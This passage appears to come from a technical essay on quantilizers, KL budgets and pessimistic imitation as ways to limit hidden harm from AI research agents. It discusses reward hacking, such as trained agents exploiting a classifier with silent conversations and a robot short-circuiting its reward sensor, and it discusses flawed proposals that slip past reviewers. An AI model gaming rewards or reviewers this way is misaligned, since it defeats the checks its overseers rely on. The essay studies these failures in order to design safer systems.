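| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The less optimized version won every comparison. Doubling the length of the conversation on the same budget didn't weaken the effect. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token had halved. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should count the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

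The experiment supports part of the theory. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and it seems unlikely that one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher ignoring a student. So the base model probably gives silence more probability than people do, and training found it. But the theorem's near-optimal policies are simple because they earn a high reward, whereas silence is simple anyway and happens to earn a high reward under this classifier. A silent teacher is also merely a bad teacher, and Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator.

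### Whether the theorem applies to quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization as a closely related approach but prove nothing about it. The following is an inference from the last step of their proof.

Suppose a quantilizer chooses a whole sequence of actions at once, and the score depends only on that sequence. The last step implies that near-optimal sequences have a total probability of at least 2^−Δ under the imitator. These sequences score highest, so they count first toward the quantilizer's top q fraction. The quantilizer picks one of them with probability at least 2^−Δ/q, and always does if q is 2^−Δ or less. This happens even if no human would ever take such a sequence. The guarantee still holds relative to the imitator, but it no longer applies to human behavior.

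How worrying this is depends on Δ. If Δ is 10 bits, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose a near-optimal sequence at least about 10% of the time. At 20 bits, the minimum probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. The program has to contain a search procedure, a description of the score and a test for the event, so a few hundred bits seems a more realistic guess. At 300 bits, the minimum is around 10⁻⁸⁸, which is too small to matter for any quantilizer that someone would build.

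The same 300 bits equal 208 nats. An agent with a KL limit of 0.01 nats per word could accumulate that much divergence over about 21,000 words, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses among whole proposals has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from its base. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to large KL budgets than to quantilizers with a moderate q.

The silent teacher result suggests the same, since agents with a KL budget of 10 nats could not reliably keep the conversation silent. If their training was close to optimal, silent conversations have a probability below 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral, and a 0.01-quantilizer over whole conversations would produce one of them less than 0.5% of the time.

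However, 2^−Δ is only a minimum. An imitator can give far more probability to an action that people would never take if its training data leave it unclear whether they would. Suppose the researchers it imitates would never test new software on a working hospital network, but the data contain no occasion on which they could have. A careful predictor that isn't sure they would refuse might give the test a probability of 3%. If the reviewer likes realistic tests, a 0.01-quantilizer could then propose this one every time. New research questions constantly produce this kind of uncertainty, and it can lead to such proposals even without a complicated program to exploit it.

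### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take their proposed remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper also keeps a weighted list of models of the people it imitates, but doesn't average them. It works in three steps.

1. Rank the models by their current weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
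2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. Use the remaining probability to ask a person what to do.

The hospital example has three models of the researchers, with α = 0.05. The imitator drops Model 3 because its weight, 0.01, is less than 0.05 times the models' combined weight of 1.

| Proposal | Model 1 (weight 0.90) | Model 2 (weight 0.09) | Model 3 (weight 0.01) | Weighted average | Minimum over models 1 and 2 |
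|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot study | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.676 | 0.50 |
| Replication | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.298 | 0.30 |
| Test on the hospital network | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0 |

The minimums add up to 0.8, so the pessimistic imitator asks a person 20% of the time. Suppose model 1 is correct and the researchers would never propose the hospital test. If the reviewer ranks that test first, a 0.02-quantilizer based on the weighted average always proposes it, while one based on the minimums never does.

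#### Restoring the human guarantee

The pessimistic imitator gives each action a the probability γ_min(a), the lowest that any of the kept models assigns to it. If the correct model is among those kept, γ_min(a) can't exceed γ(a), the probability that the people take that action. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is also within that divergence of the people's policy.

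The same fact restores the quantilizer's guarantee, though this is again an inference from their result. Rank the actions by score as before, and choose each with a probability of at most γ_min(a)/q. Then

Q(a) ≤ γ_min(a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q,

and the rest of Taylor's proof gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q for the actions the system chooses. The imitation error δ no longer appears. In the running example, the imitator can give the flawed proposal at most its human probability of 0.0001, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most 1% of the time.

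Two small terms remain. If the minimums add up to less than q, the system can't use up all its probability and asks a person instead, which adds at most the ordinary human cost, E_γ[c]. The imitator may also drop the correct model at some point. The probability of this is at most α/w, where w is the correct model's starting weight, so it adds at most (α/w) × C. Unlike δC, this term is not divided by q, and designers can shrink it by lowering α.

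A quantilizer also needs less agreement among the models than the imitator does. The imitator asks for help whenever the minimums add up to less than 1, but a 0.01-quantilizer needs them to add up to only 0.01. It can work without help even if the models disagree about most of what researchers would propose, though it then loses the proposals they disagree about, which may include the most original ones.

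#### What pessimism costs

In the paper's example, the imitator copies a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It starts with about half a million models of the agent's habits. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. Clients make requests in only about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests.

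The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this. The cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare. But with the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴, and if all the models start out equally likely, the upper bound on that sum is about 10⁵⁰. The guarantee against dropping the correct model is much stronger, with at most about a 5 in a billion chance of failure.

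Long texts are harder than restaurant recommendations. Suppose that the minimums add up to 0.98 at each word of a 500-word proposal. Over the whole text they add up to 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a 0.01-quantilizer would have to ask a person 99.6% of the time. It could avoid asking only if the models agreed on about 99.1% of the probability at each word. Taking the minimum of the models' probabilities over whole texts instead of word by word leaves more probability, and the guarantee still holds.

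Pessimism about which actions are harmful has a similar drawback. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports experiments on a guardrail that judges each action by a range of plausible theories. When a low threshold admitted many theories, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. It has to compare an enormous number of models, one of which must describe the people exactly, and the designers need to know roughly what starting weight that model has to choose α. A more practical substitute is to train several language models and take the minimum of their probabilities. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the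 important possibilities. Their caution seems right, since models trained on the same data by the same method may all have the same surplus probability, and taking the minimum wouldn't remove it.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent asks a human mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero over time, even when some mistakes are permanent. They describe this as possibly the first formal proof of its kind.

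But the total shortfall can grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. With ten dimensions, the limit on the average shortfall per step falls by only about half over a million steps. Research questions probably differ in many more than ten dimensions. The agent aims only to match its mentor, so the result would provide a safer base distribution but no gain in quality over human work.

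### What a language model imitates

In practice, an imitator would probably be a large language model. Most available models have been post-trained on instructions and human preferences to turn them from text predictors into assistants, and this makes their writing less like human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the openings of human texts. The post-trained models reused fewer long word sequences from a large collection of human text than the base models did.

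*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found a similar difference with commercial detectors of machine-written text. Text from unmodified base models often passed as human, and so did text from post-trained models after further training on ordinary text. A detector's accuracy also gives a minimum for δ. If it can tell a model's texts from an equal number of human ones 95% of the time, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.9. Most of that distance may be harmless style, but the δC/q bound guarantees little for a post-trained model when δ is that large.

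A base model is therefore a better choice for the base distribution than an assistant model. Even if a detector classifies the model's text as human, that is weak evidence about rare harm, because detectors measure how a text is written, not whether the safety test it proposes would work.

#### Machine-written research in the training data

A perfect imitator of recent papers would be imitating language models as well as people. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted words that are typical of language models in the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers. They estimate that 54% of the papers from 2025 show signs of language-model use, and at least 36% do under every set of assumptions they tried. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), which used different methods and covered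 every field, estimated the share at only about 10% for papers published in 2024.

Most of this may not matter for hidden costs. Almost all authors who admit to using a model say they used it for grammar, clarity or editing, which doesn't change the research they propose.

More recent evidence suggests a larger change. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server in physics and mathematics, broke from their long-run trend around the beginning of 2026, after the release of models that can work on their own for long periods. Contaldi had an AI model collect the data and write the first draft. Mathematics submissions without a computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Contaldi's evidence is indirect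 because it consists of submission counts and authorship records, and the timing alone can't show that models wrote the additional papers.

If models choose the content, the hidden cost of the base can change. Suppose half of the proposals in the training data come from AI systems, which make the flawed proposal ten times as often as people do. Its probability in the mixture rises from 0.0001 to 0.00055, so a 0.01-quantilizer's maximum chance of picking it rises from 1% to 5.5%.

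Quantilizers could make this worse by contributing to their own training data. Suppose the flawed proposal has a base probability of 0.0001 and the reviewer always ranks it first. The first 0.01-quantilizer then picks it 1% of the time. If half of the next imitator's training data comes from that quantilizer, the proposal's base probability rises to about 0.005, and the second quantilizer picks it about half the time. Another round raises the base probability to about 0.25, and the third quantilizer picks it every time. Each quantilizer still satisfies the guarantee relative to its own base. Designers can prevent this by keeping the system's own output out of the data, but they can't easily remove output from other people's systems.

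Disclosure statements won't help much. Saad and Ting found them in only 0.81% of the 2025 papers, or about one for every 66 papers with a trace. The trace is also fading as authors learn to avoid the words that reveal model use. The excess of those words more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

Using only papers from before late 2022 avoids most of the problem, as long as designers take the original versions, because a paper posted in 2019 and revised in 2024 may contain machine-written text. But an imitator trained only on old papers would be uncertain about recent questions, where surplus probability does the most damage.

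What people write about AI can also affect a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary discussion of AI showed misaligned behaviour more often than models trained without it, although filtering out the discussion made no difference on one set of questions taken from textbooks. Adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving safely, about 1% of the training text, helped much more than filtering did. A base model asked to continue a text by an AI system may therefore draw on stories about dangerous machines. Designers who want the distribution of what researchers would propose should present each question as a researcher would meet it, with nothing in the prompt to suggest that an AI is answering.

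## Long projects and many runs

The cost guarantee covers a single choice, but a research project involves many. Researchers pick a question, run a pilot study, look at the results, change the design and try again. If a system quantilizes each of these decisions, the guarantee for the whole project weakens with every step.

### How the limit grows

The limits on the density ratio multiply across a project's decisions, as they do when a system quantilizes a proposal sentence by sentence. The difference is that the world responds between decisions, for instance through how an experiment turns out. It responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so its part cancels when we compare the system with people. The limit for T decisions is therefore

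(1/q)^T.

A system that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately at q = 0.5 can make a project up to 1,024 times as likely as it is among people. Quantilizing one complete plan at q = 0.5 makes any project at most twice as likely.

The full factor of 1,024 applies only to harm that requires a particular choice at every step. Suppose researchers skip a routine check half the time at each of ten steps, and a project does serious damage only if they skip all ten, because any one check would catch the problem. That happens in one human project in 1,024. If the reviewer prefers quick results, a system that quantilizes each step at q = 0.5 skips every check in every project. Each skipped check looks normal on its own, because researchers skip it half the time.

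Designers can also fix a factor for the whole project and work backwards. The table does this for a factor of 100, on the assumption that the project's score is the sum of independent, normally distributed step scores.

| Decisions | q at each step | Gain in total score (standard deviations of the total) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.4 |

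Picking from the best 1% of whole projects would gain 2.7 in every row, so spreading a fixed limit over many small decisions wastes most of it. Designers do better to concentrate the selection on a few decisions, because a step at which the system only imitates γ has a density ratio of 1. For example, they could quantilize the choice of question and the final design at q = 0.1 each and imitate people everywhere else, for a total factor of 100.

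Current research agents make far more than ten decisions. The agents in the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues each ran hundreds of experiments. If an agent made 300 decisions and discarded only the worst 1% of actions each time, the factor would still reach about 20.

### Why whole plans are hard to choose

A system that picks one complete plan has the better guarantee, but it needs a base distribution of complete human projects, each of which can take months.

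The larger difficulty is that a fixed plan can't respond to results. If the pilot study shows that the equipment is broken, the system runs the main experiment anyway. A plan could contain an instruction for every contingency, but even if each step has only two possible results, a ten-step plan needs 1,023 instructions and a 20-step plan more than a million. People don't write such plans, so there is no human distribution of them to sample from.

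An alternative is to have an imitator carry out the project n times from start to finish, reacting to results as a person would, and then keep the best finished project. The density ratio is at most n, as in best-of-n. However, any harm done along the way is on average n times that of one human project, because the system does the work n times. This method suits projects that run on an isolated computer and can do harm only once somebody uses the result. It is also expensive. At the $3,000 of model credit that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent, 100 attempts would cost $300,000, not counting GPUs.

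### Repeated games and Kosoy's quantilal policies

In a MIRI paper, Taylor warns about repeated games, where an agent faces a similar decision again and again. Over 100 independent rounds, good and bad luck even out, so the best 1% of whole sequences score only about 0.27 standard deviations per round above the average. A system that picks from them is barely better than an imitator. If it quantilizes every round at q = 0.01 instead, it gains 2.7 standard deviations per round, but the limit on the density ratio for the whole sequence rises from 100 to 100^100.

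Taylor also considered a series of independent games in which both the score and the hidden cost add up across rounds. The single-decision theorem then applies to each round separately, so the total expected cost is at most 100 times the human total, and the system keeps the full gain of 2.7 per round. The skipped checks don't fit this assumption because the harm depends on all ten steps together.

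In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to rounds that affect one another. She used a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice with finitely many states and actions. The chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action. For a research project, the states might be "pilot running", "main experiment running" and "paper under review".

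Kosoy assumes that each state has its own hidden penalty, which is never negative, and that the hidden cost of a project is the average penalty over the states it passes through, weighted by how much each time step counts. The designers know the scores but not the penalties. They know only that the average penalty is at most k when a trusted reference policy, such as a human researcher's, makes the decisions. The expected true value of a policy is then at least

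average score − k × r,

where r is the largest ratio between the share of time the policy spends in a state and the share the reference policy spends there. The proof is like Taylor's, with the worst case placing all the penalty on the state that has the largest ratio. Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it makes this guaranteed value as high as possible.

Because r compares time spent in states rather than whole histories, it doesn't have to grow with the length of the project. If each skipped check did its own separate damage, a policy that skipped all of them would spend twice as much time in states with a skipped check as people do, so the factor would be 2 rather than 1,024.

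Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy always exists and that it can choose actions using only the current state and the number of steps so far. If each step counts a fixed fraction as much as the one before, the policy needs only the current state and is called "stationary". Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. There is also no simple rule like "keep the top 1%", because a system can't divide its time among states however it likes. For example, it can't spend all its time writing up experiments it never runs.

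In a follow-up post, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), Kosoy shows how to find such a policy with a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the share of time spent in each state taking each action, and the guaranteed value v. The program makes v as large as possible subject to these conditions:

- The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
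- The time spent arriving in each state matches the time spent there, given how the world responds.
- States that the reference policy never visits get no time.
- For every state, v is at most the average score minus k times that state's ratio.

The policy is each action's share divided by the total for its state. The computing time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy concludes that quantilizing in this setting is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

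In research, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a state. To represent the ten skipped checks, a state has to include the number of checks the project has skipped. A policy that always skips then reaches the state "ten skipped" 1,024 times as often as people do, so the large factor returns. A realistic research state would have to include every earlier result that later work might rely on. Three hundred yes-or-no results have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be too slow. The designers would also have to know how the world responds to each action. Kosoy left for future work the case in which the system has to learn this.

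### A corrupted reward signal

Agents in long projects often get feedback as they go, and some of it may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this by giving each state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A state is corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

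Without assumptions about which states may be corrupt, no agent does well in the worst case. The reward for the shower might be corrupt, but so might the reward for baking cakes, and the robot can't tell which. So Everitt and colleagues assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that high rewards are common (at most half the states have a reward below 0.5, and likewise for other levels), and that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

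Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in it. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify and at most m of them are corrupt, so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which is 0.99 with one corrupt state in 10,000. At least 100 states qualify, so the agent has at most a 1% chance of ending up in the corrupt one, the same as a 0.01-quantilizer in the running example. The stakes are much lower, though, since the agent loses at most 1 point of reward per step in the corrupt state. The base distribution here is uniform, which is safe only because the designers assume that corrupt states are rare.

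Choosing at random among high-scoring policies would be less safe than choosing at random among high-scoring states. If one corrupt state is easy to reach, thousands of different policies may earn their high scores there, so picking one at random doesn't help. In research, the corrupt state could be a broken benchmark, and a hundred top-scoring plans might test different ideas but all evaluate them on it.

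Everitt and colleagues address this by picking only among policies that earn their reward in different states, and favouring those that earn it in many. The bound is much weaker if the agent can't stay in one good state and so spends most of its time travelling between good states. Everitt and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for practical use.

The approach was tested in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each. An agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs and, for comparison, the result of choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

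| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as an even choice would. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, it did barely better than Q-learning. The results also varied a lot between runs, as expected from an agent that picks a tile at random and stays on it. An organization that runs such an agent only once may therefore get a bad result by chance.

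### A thousand runs at once

When many agents run in parallel, by contrast, the average matters more than luck. Suppose 1,000 runs each propose a project on a different question, and for each question one human proposal in 10,000 is seriously flawed but ranked at the top by the reviewer. With q = 0.01, each run has a 1% chance of picking a flawed proposal, so the 1,000 runs produce ten on average, compared with 0.1 for 1,000 human proposals. The ratio is still 100, because both averages grow in proportion to the number of runs, but serious flaws, unlikely in a single run, are now to be expected.

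| Runs | Chance of at least one flawed proposal, people | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |

An organization that accepts a 1% chance of any flawed proposal can do about 100 runs of pure imitation, ten runs at q = 0.1, or one run at q = 0.01. No value of q keeps the chance within 1% over 1,000 runs.

Runs that share a reviewer also share its mistakes. If there is only a 10% chance that the reviewer favours this kind of flaw, and it otherwise ranks flawed proposals near the bottom, the expected number of flawed proposals selected falls from ten to one. But that average combines a 90% chance of none with a 10% chance of about ten.

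Experiments on automated research have already reached this scale. The 12-week study in which agents chose their own hypotheses used 936 agents. If each had made one proposal with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, about nine proposals would have been flawed. In work done largely at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues scored 340 methods in a single run, about three or four of which would be seriously flawed at the same rate. Neither study used a quantilizer or put its results straight into use, so these figures indicate only the volume of work. A company that relied on agents for its everyday research would probably produce more.

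### What independent review adds

If a reviewer who had no part in the selection catches 80% of flawed proposals, the expected number that get through falls from ten to two. A second reviewer who is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first's reduces it to 0.4. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.25 would also reduce the ten to 0.4, but adding reviewers is a much more efficient way to gain safety.

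However, it is hard to find two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated. The ten flawed proposals got through because the automated reviewer scored them highly, so they are the ones most likely to get past a second reviewer built on a similar model. Designers who want to know how much the second reviewer adds have to test it on flawed proposals that the first one ranked highly, because a random sample of flawed proposals would make it look better than it is.

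Everitt and colleagues proved a similar result about cross-checking. If an agent can learn the reward of a state from several other states, and at most m of those give false readings, a majority vote among more than 2m of them always recovers the true reward. Three reviewers are enough if at most one of them can be wrong. But if all three run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and adding more copies doesn't help.

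Stricter review has a cost too. Applying the average rates from *SoundnessBench* to 1,000 proposals, ten of them flawed, gives a rough idea:

| | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Flawed share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.4 | 909 | 0.8% |
| Stricter prompt | 2.0 | 358 | 0.6% |

The stricter prompt only slightly reduces the share of flawed proposals among those approved. Much of the benefit comes from approving less work, which an organization could also do by running fewer agents. The benchmark measured soundness in general, so the rates for a rare and serious flaw could be quite different. Human experts may do better, but at an hour per proposal, 1,000 proposals would take one expert about 25 weeks.

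### When later runs build on flawed results

Review is most useful before other runs start to use a result. Suppose each result relies on three results from the previous generation and is unsound if any of those is unsound or if it has a new flaw. The table gives the share of unsound results in each generation. The last column assumes a check removes 80% of new flaws before other runs use the result.

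| Generation | People (0.01% new flaws) | 0.01-quantilizer (1%) | 0.01-quantilizer with a check (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 70% | 22% |

This model overstates the spread in some ways. Many results still hold when a premise is false, and researchers sometimes find the flaw when their own experiment fails. The model also assumes that no two results share a source, but a few popular tools and datasets support a large amount of work, so the outcome depends heavily on whether one of those is flawed.

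A flawed premise also changes the base distribution for the next run. Once an organization has recorded that the flawed safety test in the running example works, perhaps half of all competent researchers would rely on it to approve a dangerous machine. Imitating people in that situation would therefore do a lot of hidden harm, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 or less could approve the machine every time.

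People would propose the flawed test and then rely on it about once in 20,000 tries, while two quantilizers in a row, each with q = 0.01, could do so once in 100, or 200 times as often. Each quantilizer satisfies its own guarantee, but together they exceed the 100-fold increase that a single choice at q = 0.01 allows.

To limit the damage, an organization can hold back each result until someone outside the project has reproduced it, and have every run record which earlier results it used. If the generations are equally large, a flawed result from the first generation has up to 120 descendants by the fifth. Without the run records, staff who discover the flaw would have no quick way to find those descendants.
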